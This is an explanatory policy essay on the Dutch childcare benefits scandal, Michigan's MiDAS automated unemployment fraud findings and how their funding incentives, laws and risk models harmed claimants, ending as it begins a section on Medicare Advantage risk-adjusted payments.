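Around 2013, the service paid about €12 billion a year in childcare, rent and other benefits to 6.9 million applicants, according to *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (Leijten and Van Huffelen, 2020). Renske Leijten, an opposition member of parliament, had put written questions to Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary responsible for benefits. The service had to grant advances within eight weeks, before it could check the claims, and it might reclaim an overpayment as much as two years later. A parent whose hours or income changed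 could therefore build up a debt without noticing. In 2009 one of the service's managers wrote that people failed to report changes on time because the rules were complicated and they did not know them.

The service also interpreted the law to mean that a parent who could not show she had paid her full share of the year's childcare bill lost the entire benefit for that year.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €20,000. The state pays 90%, or €18,000, and the parent owes the other €2,000 but can prove she paid only €1,500. Under a proportional rule, €19,500 of the costs would count and she would be entitled to 90% of that, €17,550, so she would repay €450. Under the all-or-nothing reading, she repays the full €18,000, 40 times as much. Because poorer parents received more, they had more to lose. Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a parent who testified to the second inquiry, described the service's attitude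 as merciless, "simply everything to zero".

The Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, upheld this reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Until then, parents who appealed had little chance of winning, and Dutch officials, unlike their Australian counterparts, could tell themselves that the courts agreed with them.

### How the risk model chose claims

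On 21 April 2013 the television programme Brandpunt reported that people from Bulgaria had been defrauding the benefits system. The service was already planning a pilot of a risk classification model, which the consultancy Deloitte had proposed. Four days after the broadcast, managers decided to speed up the work, and staff developed, tested and launched the model over one long weekend at the end of April.

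The model scored each new claim, and each change to an existing claim, for the risk that it contained an error. Experienced staff chose the model's risk indicators from what they had seen in their work, and nobody tested beforehand whether the indicators predicted errors. The indicators for childcare benefit included income, single parenthood and the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which reveals whether someone immigrated. Those for rent benefit included the number of times a person had moved, the floor space per person and whether the rent was divisible by ten.

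Not being Dutch raised the score for both benefits, although foreigners with a valid residence permit can qualify for them. The Dutch data protection authority judged this use of nationality discriminatory. In 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and two other unlawful uses of nationality data.

Monique van de Bospoort, who ran enforcement at the service from October 2016, testified under oath in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023) that about 60,000 new claims and a few hundred thousand changes came in each month. Her teams checked perhaps 1,000 of the highest-scoring ones by hand. The service held back the advance while it waited for evidence. The Belastingdienst (Tax Administration) plan for the extra checks, *Businesscase Intensivering Toezicht Toeslagen* (2013), summed up this rule in English as "No show, no money". A claimant could wait three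 months, and the service could extend that by another three. Meanwhile, parents had to pay the whole childcare bill or go without the care.

Staff fed the results of these checks back into the model as training cases. Van de Bospoort's team worried that if they mostly examined single parents on low incomes, they would mostly find errors in that group, and the model would go on selecting it. In 2016 Deloitte noted that the service was not retraining the model regularly and that staff did not understand the scores.

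The service also had a cruder filter, called hot/hor for "high benefit, high risk", which picked out every claim above €20,000 a year. Tax inspectors had devised this kind of filter for VAT. It singled out poor families when applied to benefits, because they receive the largest amounts.

The two filters pushed in the same direction. According to figures the service gave the Donner committee in 2019, 82% of the group at highest risk had a family income below €20,000, compared with 7% of other claimants, and 87% were single, compared with 14%. About 21% were not Dutch, compared with 4.5%. Van Huffelen later said this was partly because low earners get the most benefit, but she could not rule out bias. The inquiry could not settle the question either, because the files the finance ministry supplied did not include the model, its inputs or its results.

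### Checks that had to pay for themselves

The extra checks needed staff, whom the Tax Administration would have to pay, while the savings would go to the ministries that funded the benefits. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment funded childcare benefit, and the Ministry of the Interior funded rent benefit. The finance ministry therefore asked both to contribute. *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Minister-President* (Leijten and Van Huffelen, 2020), a second exchange from the same day, reports that the two ministries agreed to fund the measures with €33 million a year, and that the Tax Administration would make up the difference if the savings came to less than that.

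Each ministry gave €16.5 million. The benefits service received €25 million of the total, and the other €8 million paid for work on the population register and digital services. The ministries deducted the money from their benefit budgets in advance and booked it as savings, as was done with Robodebt.

The 2013 plan promised far more than €33 million.

| € million | 2014 | 2015 | Each year from 2016 |
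|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cut in benefit spending | 245.6 | 234.6 | 122.8 |
| Cost of the measures | 33.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| Net saving | 212.6 | 201.6 | 89.8 |

Officials reached these figures by assuming that the risk profiles would flag 120,000 claims a year, the midpoint of a range from 40,000 to 200,000, and that 40% of those claimants would not be entitled to the money. They counted only half of the withheld money as a lasting saving, because without the new checks the service would have paid it out and later recovered about half. The saving looks twice as large in the first two years because the lost recoveries come later. For example, withholding a €100 advance in 2014 saves €100 that year but leaves the service €50 less to recover in 2016.

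A hit rate of 40% also means that officials expected 60% of the flagged claims, or 72,000 a year, to be valid. They assigned no monetary value to the delay those people would face. In the pilot, the hit rate had risen from 30% in April 2013 to more than 85% in June, but this may not reflect how many claims were invalid. Under a rule of "no show, no money", a person who failed to turn up with documents could look the same as one who had no right to benefit. Van Huffelen confirmed in 2020 that the government had taken no scientific advice on funding the measures this way.

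The government had set a savings figure for childcare benefit on weak grounds before. In 2011 the Tax Administration estimated that tackling childcare benefit fraud would bring in €10 million a year, too little to meet a savings target the coalition had already adopted. Under pressure from the finance ministry and the prime minister's department, the Ministry of Social Affairs raised the figure to €25 million. The inquiry found nothing to support the increase.

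Between April 2014 and 2016 the service hired about 100 people, roughly half the number planned, and set up four "intensive supervision" teams. The teams were supposed to uncover patterns of fraud by looking at a claimant's whole history. They found little fraud, and under pressure to get through more files they narrowed their work to checking whether a particular claim was correct. They still had to earn back their cost, and they did so by correcting ordinary mistakes. The service monitored its results against a target of €25 million a year, about a fifth of the €122.8 million the plan had forecast.

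### Meeting the target in order to escape it

By September 2018 the service was short of the €25 million. Its managers had wanted to end the arrangement for some time because they thought the counting method no longer suited their work. But they needed the agreement of the Ministries of Social Affairs and the Interior, which expected the money.

Van de Bospoort testified that managers thought the conversation would go better if they met the target that year too: "Then you sit a little more comfortably at the table." So they ordered 2,000 extra checks on claims above €20,000. They chose large claims because some errors turn up in any group, and an error in a large claim counts for more. The department that handled objections provided staff for 1,000 extra checks. In December the service postponed its decisions on 1,950 objections by six weeks.

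A committee member suggested to her that missing the target would have been better proof that it did not work. She replied that managers had not considered that. She conceded that the strategy came at the expense of claimants, but maintained that the extra checks were ordinary tests of whether a claim was lawful.

The operator here wanted to stop, and the funders had the authority to do so. But the service also gained from the arrangement. It had only about 900 staff, and Van de Bospoort feared losing the teams if the money went back. Her account helps explain the managers' choice, because they could not reject the target without risking the loss of staff they needed for other work.

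### Why better prevention looked like failure

The service measured its yield by the errors it caught, so the yield fell when people made fewer errors. Suppose staff check 1,000 claims, 40% are unfounded, and each unfounded claim would have cost €4,000. They withhold €1.6 million, and half of that, €800,000, counts as yield. If a clearer form then halves the error rate, the state wrongly pays out less than before, but the same 1,000 checks yield only €400,000. Staff would have to check twice as many claims to reach the old figure.

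In 2018 the Tax Administration told the ministries that the measured yield was falling as it prevented more incorrect claims, and that the claims it selected needed correcting less often. Hans van der Vlist, director of the fiscal investigation service, called funding better supervision and then taking the money away when supervision improved an entirely perverse incentive.

The measure also favoured corrections made early in the year, because it counted only payments prevented in the rest of that year. If a parent was due to receive €300 a month too much, stopping the excess before the March payment prevented ten overpayments, or €3,000. Stopping it before the November payment prevented two, or €600, even though the correction might also fix the next year's advance. The service counted every reduction in its favour but did not subtract the extra money it paid on claims that turned out to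 be too low, which were about 8% of those selected as high risk.

### The charge of moral corruption

The Donner committee compared the arrangement to bribery, saying that people would call it corruption if an official had to top up his income from the fines he imposed. It argued that an organisation funded this way gains an interest in cutting as many benefits as possible to avoid a budget shortfall, and called this a form of "moral corruption". Van Huffelen said she agreed.

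Her other answers complicate the charge. She said the yield included only money that the service had not yet paid out, not advances that parents had to repay after a check. She added that the €25 million had never been part of the Tax Administration's internal performance agreements, and that the service's share of the budget did not depend on the result.

Van de Bospoort, by contrast, testified that at first only recovered money counted, and that the service later persuaded the ministries to include prevented payments. The documents are more consistent with Van Huffelen's account, since officials had already based the 2013 plan on unpaid advances, and Van de Bospoort did not take over enforcement until three years later.

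If Van Huffelen is right, the huge repayment demands that made the scandal notorious did not count towards the €25 million target, so the service did not ruin families in order to meet it. Her account would also weaken the inquiry committee's criticism that postponing objections helped the business case by delaying the reversal of wrongful recoveries. If the yield never included those recoveries, reversing them could not lower it. The service would have gained mainly staff time from the postponement, and perhaps some delay in paying advances that it had wrongly refused.

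The arrangement still deserves criticism. Withholding a valid advance for months seriously harms a family on €20,000 a year. A check could also lead to a repayment demand, even though the demand earned no credit. Whatever the performance agreements said, Van Huffelen acknowledged that in both 2015 and 2018 the service adjusted the number of high-risk claims it checked because it would otherwise have missed the target for at least one benefit. Donner's comparison therefore fits the guarantee to the two ministries, which gave the Tax Administration a reason to fear a low yield, but it fits the debts much less well.

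### The same deal at the benefits agency

The incentive was more direct at UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits. In 2013 the Ministry of Social Affairs asked it for ways to save money through stricter supervision. UWV drew up its own business case, with an expected net yield of €43 million, and began building risk models to find claimants who might be breaking the rules. UWV did count recovered benefits as yield. There too, an improvement made the forecast harder to meet, because claimants could hardly misreport their earnings once the agency started taking income data automatically from payroll records.

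The UWV case also shows how a refund liability can discourage a funder from correcting past decisions. A law that took effect in January 2013 introduced heavy fines for benefit claimants who broke the rules. In November 2014 the highest court for social security ruled that every fine had to be proportionate. UWV wanted to review all the fines it had imposed under the new law, and its chairman, Bruno Bruins, recalled thinking that this would wipe the slate clean. The agency told the minister, Lodewijk Asscher, that the fines came to about €40 million and that correcting them would cost about €10 million. Asscher decided against a full review because, according to the ministry's documents, the law did not require one, it would set a precedent, and it would cause a budget shortfall.

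Daniëlle Schiet, who led the introduction of the new law, recalled that starting six months late cost about €50 million in savings already counted in the budget. The delay followed severe criticism from the Council of State. The ministry had to find the money elsewhere, and she felt pressure to move faster.

### Separating the law, the model and the target

The amount that parents lost depended on how many the service checked, how many of those had made an error, and how much it reclaimed for each error. If it checked 1,000 parents and 30% had made the small mistake in the earlier example, they would have repaid 300 × €450, or €135,000, under a proportional rule. Under the all-or-nothing reading, they would have repaid 300 × €18,000, or €5.4 million. Switching to the proportional rule would therefore have cut the total by 97.5%, compared with 50% for halving the number of checks.

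The size of the debts depended mostly on the law. The first large repayment demands with serious consequences came in 2008–2010, before the model or the business case existed. The model influenced who faced a check. Removing its bias would have spread the same ruinous debts over a different group of parents. Under a proportional law, the biased model would still have discriminated, but it would have harmed the people it selected far less. The target affected how many claims the service examined in a lean year and which kind, and in 2018 it also made people wait longer for a decision on their objections.

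Many of the worst cases began with tips about a childminding agency rather than with a model score, although officials later added scores to the files. In 2013 the Tax Administration set up a team known as CAF to pursue "facilitators", such as agencies that it suspected of helping parents to cheat. When an agency came under suspicion, the Tax Administration stopped the benefits of all its clients at once and left the parents to prove that they were entitled to them. The Donner committee found "institutional bias" in these cases. In one of them, in Eindhoven, the National Ombudsman found that parents waited an average of 18 months for a decision on an objection, although the law allowed six weeks.

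The business case did affect these cases, because the teams it paid for also handled CAF files. In late 2014 the service decided to send the teams fewer of these files because nobody could tell whether the tips were useful. Van de Bospoort pointed out that a suspicion about an agency did not mean its customers had done anything wrong.

### How each part ended

The Tax Administration kept a separate fraud blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). It used the list to record suspicions about some 270,000 people, often without investigating them, and those people did not know they were on it.

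| Part | When it ended |
|---|---|
| Nationality as an indicator for childcare benefit | October 2018 |
| Monitoring of the yield | Early 2019 |
| Risk classification model | 2019 |
| All-or-nothing reading of the law | October 2019 |
| FSV blacklist | February 2020 |
| Second nationalities of Dutch citizens stored in the payment system | June 2020 |
| Annual transfer of €33 million | Still running in April 2020 |
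| Payment system | Still in use in 2024 |

Officials from the finance ministry and the ministries that paid for the benefits agreed among themselves to stop monitoring the yield, but no single authority ended the whole arrangement. The Tax Administration had already warned them that it would miss the target for 2018. Managers had feared that giving up the target would mean losing the funding, but the budget transfer it had justified continued, and the service could keep its teams without having to prove what they brought in.

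The court ended the most damaging part of the scandal without needing funding from anyone. Reporters at RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw did much to expose it, and the second inquiry credited persistent investigative journalism with bringing it to light.

Data on second nationalities remained after the rules were gone. The Tax Administration removed it from its central register in 2015, but in January 2020 the payment system still held the second nationalities of 110,000 Dutch citizens.

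### The bill in 2026

In December 2020 the government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000, regardless of how much they had lost. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents. According to the government's half-yearly progress report, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), nearly all the assessments were finished by the start of 2026, so the total should have changed little since.

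NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that the compensation budget is heading towards €12 billion. That is more than 70 times the €165 million that the two ministries paid for the extra checks from 2014 to 2018. Most of the harm came from the law and the CAF cases rather than from these checks, but the comparison shows that the sums that drove decisions in 2018 had little to do with what the state would eventually owe.

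Some of the €12 billion went to the wrong people. Seven sources close to the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If they are right, that is close to half of all recognised victims and at least €600 million. The parents do not have to repay the money. Senior officials and politicians had ignored several internal warnings about the problem, and the extra cases delayed help for people the service had actually wronged. This time the error favoured claimants, but those in charge again had a reason not to look closely, because few politicians would want to tell parents after such a scandal that they were not victims.

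In 2017, Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser at the benefits service, wrote a memo urging it to compensate parents in one of the CAF cases, but her superiors did not act on it. She is now the state secretary in charge of compensation and hopes to finish it by the end of 2027, but thousands of objections are still open. According to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026), the foundation that handles many of the claims for additional damages settles about 300 a month and would need to settle at least 675 to meet that date.

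The state's liability may still grow. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of a parent caught up in the scandal, in a case the children had brought themselves. On 3 December, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, three members of parliament from different parties, put questions to the state secretary about the ruling (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

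## Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to collect unemployment taxes and pay benefits from October 2013 until November 2026. For the first 22 months, the agency also used it to issue fraud findings against claimants. MiDAS could add a penalty of four times the debt, compared with a 10% fee under Robodebt. The penalties went into an account that the state later used to pay for job training.

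Michigan was short of money when it ordered the system. According to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, unemployment had peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 crisis, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. Around that time, the state's Auditor General found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. The state intended the new system to raise revenue as well as save work.

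The fullest account of how MiDAS worked is the *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, which the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan issued in a lawsuit by five claimants. The software company FAST Enterprises designed the platform. The consultancy CSG Government Solutions recommended automation partly to "reverse the Agency culture", in which staff were reluctant to find people guilty of fraud and thought the consequences too harsh.

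### From a mismatch to a finding of fraud

Under Michigan law, a claimant commits fraud only if she obtains an overpayment through an intentional and material misstatement or omission. MiDAS could search records for signs of an overpayment, but it could not tell whether the claimant had intended to mislead the agency.

MiDAS first compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer had not listed wages by week, MiDAS spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Robodebt similarly averaged a year's income over fortnights, and both methods had the same effect on people who had worked for only part of the period.

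MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. The system searched the previous six years of claims, so many of the people it contacted no longer received benefits and had little reason to check their online accounts. Those who had chosen paperless contact got a generic email that told them to log in but did not mention fraud. The rest got a letter at their last known address. MiDAS kept using the same address even after the post office returned letters as undeliverable.

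Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. If they missed the deadline, the system concluded by default that they had knowingly deceived the agency. A reply could also lead to a finding of fraud. The form asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, then gave her eight possible answers to why she believed she was entitled to benefits. Three of those answers always produced a finding of fraud, even if she had denied any intent: that she needed the money, that someone else had certified for her, or that someone else had filed her claim.

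A claimant had 30 days to appeal. The penalty was twice the overpayment for a first finding below $500 and four times the overpayment for larger sums or repeat findings. The debt also accrued interest at 1% a month. If she did not pay, the agency could take her tax refunds and part of her wages.

Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks in 2014. She offered the identical amounts as evidence of income spreading. MiDAS calculated an overpayment of $362 a week:

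13 × $362 = $4,706

4 × $4,706 = $18,824

She therefore owed $23,530 before interest. Had the agency treated the discrepancy as an honest mistake, she would have owed at most $4,706.

Staff could take over any stage except generating the questionnaire. The agency later estimated that only about 14.8% of the period's fraud findings might have been fully automatic. But staff who decided cases themselves used the same decision trees as the software, and it is hard to tell how much they added. An employee opened the files of another claimant, Hyon Pak, and an automated process closed them about four hours later with four findings of fraud. A claims examiner nevertheless swore that she had decided his case.

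### How many findings were wrong

The agency first reviewed more than 22,000 MiDAS fraud determinations and found that 93% were wrong, according to *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (Gielczyk 2019), a brief for the legislature's House Fiscal Agency. In August 2017, the agency announced the results of a larger review of more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed a fraud penalty. It reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%, and promised refunds of $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*. The month before, the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

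The 93% figure from the first review covers only computer-generated findings, not cases that staff helped decide. The Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group, reported a 44% error rate for a separate batch of findings made with some human oversight. Human involvement seems to have helped, but a process that wrongly accuses almost half of the people it finds guilty is still very bad. The League also blamed a wider presumption of guilt at the agency.

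Examiners overturned every finding based only on a claimant's failure to answer the questionnaire, so a reversal did not always mean that the claimant had done nothing wrong. Some of these people may have received money they were not due, and a few may have lied to get it, but failing to respond did not prove either.

The false findings did lasting damage. Carr describes people who lost homes, cars and the chance of a lease, and some who went bankrupt.

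### Where the penalties went

Repaid benefits went back to the trust fund that pays unemployment insurance, while penalties and interest went to the Penalty and Interest Account. In Cole's case, the trust fund stood to recover $4,706 and the account to gain $18,824. The account would have received no fraud penalty for an honest mistake, so its gain depended on whether Cole had intended fraud, which the software could not determine.

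Michigan's fiscal year starts in October, so MiDAS went live on the first day of fiscal 2014. The figures below come from Gielczyk.

| Fiscal year | Revenue ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Year-end balance ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 13.1 | 5.1 | 18.8 |
| 2011 | 16.7 | 32.4 | 3.1 |
| 2012 | 18.5 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| 2013 | 26.7 | 1.9 | 35.1 |
| 2014 | 29.4 | 1.1 | 63.5 |
| 2015 | 47.7 | 1.1 | 110.0 |
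| 2016 | 61.0 | 11.6 | 159.5 |
| 2017 | 31.2 | 30.7 | 159.9 |
| 2018 | 44.5 | 44.4 | 160.1 |

Revenue more than doubled between fiscal 2014 and 2016. It peaked in the year after the agency stopped making automatic findings, which is plausible because collection often began months or years after a finding, so old findings could still bring in money.

But revenue had also doubled between 2010 and 2013, before MiDAS existed. Employers pay into the account too, mainly when they are late with their unemployment taxes. Much of the balance's growth came from low spending. Federal money covered most of the agency's running costs, so the state spent only about $1 million a year from the account in 2014 and 2015.

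Gielczyk calls the share of the increase that came from wrongly accused people "unknown". The League attributed the increased balance largely to money wrongly collected from workers, but the refunds suggest a smaller share. If revenue had stayed at its 2013 level, the account would have taken in about $80 million over the next three years instead of $138 million. The $20.8 million in refunds is 36% of that $58 million difference, and some of it was probably repaid benefits, which never went into the account. This estimate is rough because people who had appealed successfully may have received other refunds.

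At first the state could use the account only to administer unemployment insurance. In 2014 the governor moved the agency into a new Talent Investment Agency. In 2015, as revenue grew, Public Act 57 let the whole Talent Investment Agency spend the money, including on job training. The fiscal 2016 budget took $15.6 million from the account to expand a skilled trades programme, later called Going Pro. The next year, the state moved $10 million from the account into its general budget to cover a shortfall, and somebody sued to have it returned.

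Legislators relied more on the account after the false accusations became public. For fiscal 2018, the governor proposed taking $25.6 million for training, the Senate $30.6 million and the House $51.7 million. The League asked them to spend the surplus only on repaying the wrongly accused, and warned that spending it on other things gave the state a "perverse incentive" to collect as much in penalties as possible. The final budget gave Going Pro and another employment programme $50.4 million, of which $14.5 million replaced money from the general budget. As with Tullock's taxi medallions, the gain had passed to people who had no part in creating it, here the trainees who would lose their places if the money disappeared.

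Spending on the training programmes cannot explain why automatic findings lasted until August 2015, because the first payments came in the fiscal year that began that October. A wish for revenue may have influenced the design of MiDAS, but hardly anyone was spending the proceeds while the software was making these findings. The later spending mattered more for refunds, since each dollar committed to training reduced the money available to repay people the state had wrongly penalised.

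### August 2015: the automatic findings stop

In April 2015, the United Auto Workers union, the Sugar Law Center (a legal non-profit in Detroit) and several accused claimants sued state officials in a case known as *Zynda*. The agency turned off automatic fraud findings that August. The lawsuit probably influenced this decision, although the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, attributed the decision only to problems with some of the system's features.

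The Auditor General had criticised the agency's handling of returned mail in July. In November, after the change, the US Department of Labor reported that Michigan's practices had broken federal law in six ways, including by inferring intent when claimants did not respond and by basing some overpayments on estimated wages.

The findings ended quickly compared with Robodebt. The agency could stop them without a court order or a new computer system by turning off one function and leaving MiDAS to process claims. It also did not have to replace money for job training, because that spending had not yet started. If legislators had widened the use of the account two years earlier, the agency might have faced more resistance.

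The parties settled *Zynda* in February 2017. The agreement barred the agency from returning to automatic findings and required it to review those it had already made. The plaintiffs did not ask for damages, according to WKAR's *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases*. Their lawyer, David Blanchard, said the state had denied the problem for too long but welcomed the agency's new leaders.

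### Old findings in the courts

The agency kept enforcing fraud findings against some claimants well after it had stopped making them automatically. It had demanded $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties from Patti Jo Cahoo, another plaintiff in the federal case. She filed for bankruptcy in 2016. In January 2017, the agency asked the bankruptcy court not to cancel her debt, arguing that she had committed fraud. About a month later, it overturned its fraud finding against her.

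Kristen Mendyk lost $5,983.71 in wages and tax refunds between May 2014 and July 2016. When the agency reconsidered her case, it mailed the result to an address from which the post office had been returning its letters for almost two years. In April 2017, as part of her bankruptcy, she admitted fraud and agreed to pay another $6,793.70.

The federal court acknowledged strong evidence of inadequate procedures, but in 2020 it refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of all 67,740 people whose cases had involved MiDAS, because their cases differed. Some people had never received a notice, others had read theirs and ignored it, and staff had been more involved in some cases than in others. People the agency had found guilty solely for not replying had a better claim to sue together, but the named plaintiffs in that group had failed to list the lawsuit as an asset when they filed for bankruptcy,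 so the judge considered them unsuitable representatives. In 2023, the appeals court granted immunity to the last two agency supervisors in the case. It reasoned that the remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took anything, and that no earlier ruling had clearly established that this was insufficient. Claims against the two private companies were still pending.

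A separate case in the state courts, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, succeeded, but slowly. Grant Bauserman and two other claimants began it in 2015. The Michigan Supreme Court settled a dispute about filing deadlines in 2019, but the agency then argued that the constitution gave the claimants no right to damages, according to an opinion of the Michigan Court of Appeals (2020). The Supreme Court rejected that argument by four votes to three on 26 July 2022. It held for the first time that people could win damages from the state for violating due process if the law offered them no other remedy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022).

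Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge approved the settlement in January 2024. It covered about 3,000 people, a small fraction of the 44,000 cases the agency had reversed, and averaged about $6,700 each before legal costs. Together, the settlement and the 2017 refunds come to $40.8 million, almost twice the refunds alone. The equivalent ratio for Robodebt was about 1.9. In both cases, the state eventually paid roughly twice what it had taken, and most people waited years even for their refunds.

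The state may have paid the settlement from the same fund that had received the penalties. The Michigan Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity's *Audited Financial Statements* mention unnamed large settlements or fines among the transfers out of the fund in fiscal 2024, the year the court approved the settlement.

### Lower penalties, then a call for more

In 2017, the legislature reduced the gain from fraud findings with a package of eight laws that significantly lowered the penalties and divided some of the money between the account and the fund that pays benefits. The laws also delayed interest on overpayments until a year after a final order. They barred the agency from charging interest when its own clerical or administrative error had caused the overpayment, and required it to refund any such interest it had already collected.

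The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's fraud penalties had become very small by 2018. It set $36,756 in penalties that year and $372,250 in 2019, according to *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), its reply to a state audit.

That audit had found the opposite fault. In December 2023, the Auditor General concluded that the agency had undercalculated fraud penalties about half the time and might have missed up to $840 million. *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud*, an article in Michigan Capitol Confidential, reports that auditors also found missing or inaccurate penalties in 21 of 25 sampled cases and blamed MiDAS's programming. The publication belongs to the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank. The Michigan Chamber of Commerce, which represents employers, publicised the finding, and two Republican legislators demanded answers from the agency's leaders.

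The missing penalties dated mostly from the pandemic. Congress had created temporary benefits that people could defraud in ways MiDAS had no rules to handle. Politicians and advocates wanted the agency to pay people quickly, and the agency said that programming extra fraud checks would have delayed payments. In April and May 2020, a programming error also let claims through before the fraud software had examined them. The agency asked for the missing penalty function in June 2022 but still did not have it 18 months later. By then, its staff and outside developers had spent most of a year on changes to stop collections affecting more than 1.8 million claimants, which a court had ordered in another lawsuit.

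The $840 million in penalties that the agency could have assessed was nearly 14 times what the account had received in its best year, but the agency could not expect to collect that amount. It attributed much of the pandemic fraud to international criminal groups, and its investigators often could not discover who had filed a claim. Even so, the audit put the agency under pressure to penalise more people, as the Auditor General's findings had done before MiDAS. Its fraud penalties were already rising, from $3.9 million in all of 2022 to $12.5 million in the first part of 2023. The agency attributed the increase to better cross-checks against other government databases and more replies from employers.

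Little of that money reached the account. In fiscal 2025, penalties and interest from claimants brought in $958,357, about 4% of the total, compared with $22.7 million from employers. False accusations no longer contribute much, but the state still depends on the account. The state was still moving out more each year than the account received, so the balance had dropped to $35.7 million, less than a quarter of its 2018 peak. At that year's rate of decline, the account would be empty in under two years.

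### Eleven years to replace the platform

After August 2015, MiDAS continued to handle every claim and tax payment. With the automatic findings stopped, the state could treat the remaining problems as something to repair. It had an outside expert review the software around the time of the 2017 reforms, but Governor Gretchen Whitmer did not ask the legislature for $75 million to upgrade it until February 2022. Bridge Michigan reported that by then the consultancy Deloitte had estimated that the state paid as much as $8.5 billion on potentially fraudulent claims during the pandemic. Steve Johnson, the Republican who chaired the House Oversight Committee, complained that officials had waited until they lost $10 billion. These losses seem to have done more to get MiDAS replaced than the harm to innocent people whose money the state had taken.

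A lack of money does not fully explain the delay in replacing MiDAS. In 2018, the Penalty and Interest Account held about twice the eventual price of a new system, and the law allowed the agency to spend it on administration, which would presumably have covered software. For years, budgets set aside about $22.7 million annually for that purpose, yet the agency spent only $1.3 million in fiscal 2018. The agency probably waited because replacing the software would have been risky and disruptive, and the function that had caused the scandal was already off. At the peak of the pandemic, it received 77 times as many claims a week as before, and changing systems then would have been very hard. Its leadership was also unstable. Julia Dale, who took over in October 2021, was its third director in 11 months.

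The agency told auditors in 2023 that its dependence on the vendor slowed even necessary changes. Such dependence also makes a system hard to replace, because the new one has to reproduce years of accumulated rules and take over every record without interrupting payments.

Procurement and construction took more than four years. The state received five bids in 2022 and expected to choose a supplier in August, but needed until November to compare them, according to Bridge Michigan. It picked Deloitte, which had also supplied staff for the agency's fraud investigations during the pandemic and had proposed the Dutch risk model. In *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system* (2022), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency put the cost at more than $78 million over ten years and promised full operation in 2025. The parties signed the contract in April 2023.

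As of November 2025, the agency planned to launch the tax functions of the new system, called MiUI, on 15 December and the benefit functions the following summer. It missed the December date because of technical problems, according to a small-business association's notice, NFIB's *New MI Unemployment System Launch Delayed for Early 2026* (2026). The tax functions opened in February 2026 and the benefit functions in November. These delays had little to do with profit from false fraud findings, which had largely ended years before.

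For the final switch, the agency closed its website, phone lines and local offices from 2 to 9 November 2026 while staff transferred the records. Briscoe (2026), in *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*, reported that people who missed their certification could submit it afterwards, but their payments might be late. MiUI went fully live on 9 November, and the old portal closed permanently.

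The new system also contains the old account histories. According to the Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026), the switch might cause some workers to receive notices that they had certified late. The agency urged them to answer any fact-finding questionnaire promptly. It said that this time it would review each case individually, and that it expected to find that most workers were not late or had a good reason.

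## Medicare Advantage payments in the United States

Medicare is the American government's health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Members can stay in traditional Medicare, which pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or join a private plan under Medicare Advantage, which pays an insurer a fixed sum for each member. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, calculates that sum by formula. Insurers receive more for members who are likely to need more care, and the formula predicts that need largely from diagnoses the insurers submit.

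The operator loses money from this flaw and outside companies gain, whereas the government gained in the Robodebt and MiDAS cases. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, publishes the main estimate of the loss. According to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), Medicare will pay the insurers $615 billion in 2026, about $76 billion more than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare. Since 2010, the law has required CMS to correct for part of the problem, insurers' heavier recording of diagnoses.

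### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

Medicare pays an insurer for each member by multiplying a base rate by the member's risk score, which is 1.0 for someone with average expected costs. To set the base rate, each insurer bids the amount it would accept to cover an average member. The law sets a maximum for each county, called the benchmark. If the bid is lower, as almost all are, Medicare pays the bid plus a rebate, usually 65% or 70% of the difference. The insurer must use the rebate for additional benefits or lower charges, although part can go to administration and profit.

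CMS's *Report to Congress* (2024) explains how the model calculates the risk score. The model sorts about 74,000 diagnosis codes into 266 categories of illness, 115 of which affect payment. If a patient has several forms of the same disease, only the most severe counts, but unrelated diseases each add to the score. Age, sex and some other characteristics also count. CMS bases the value of each category and characteristic on what traditional Medicare spends on people who have it, and uses one year's diagnoses to set the next year's payment.

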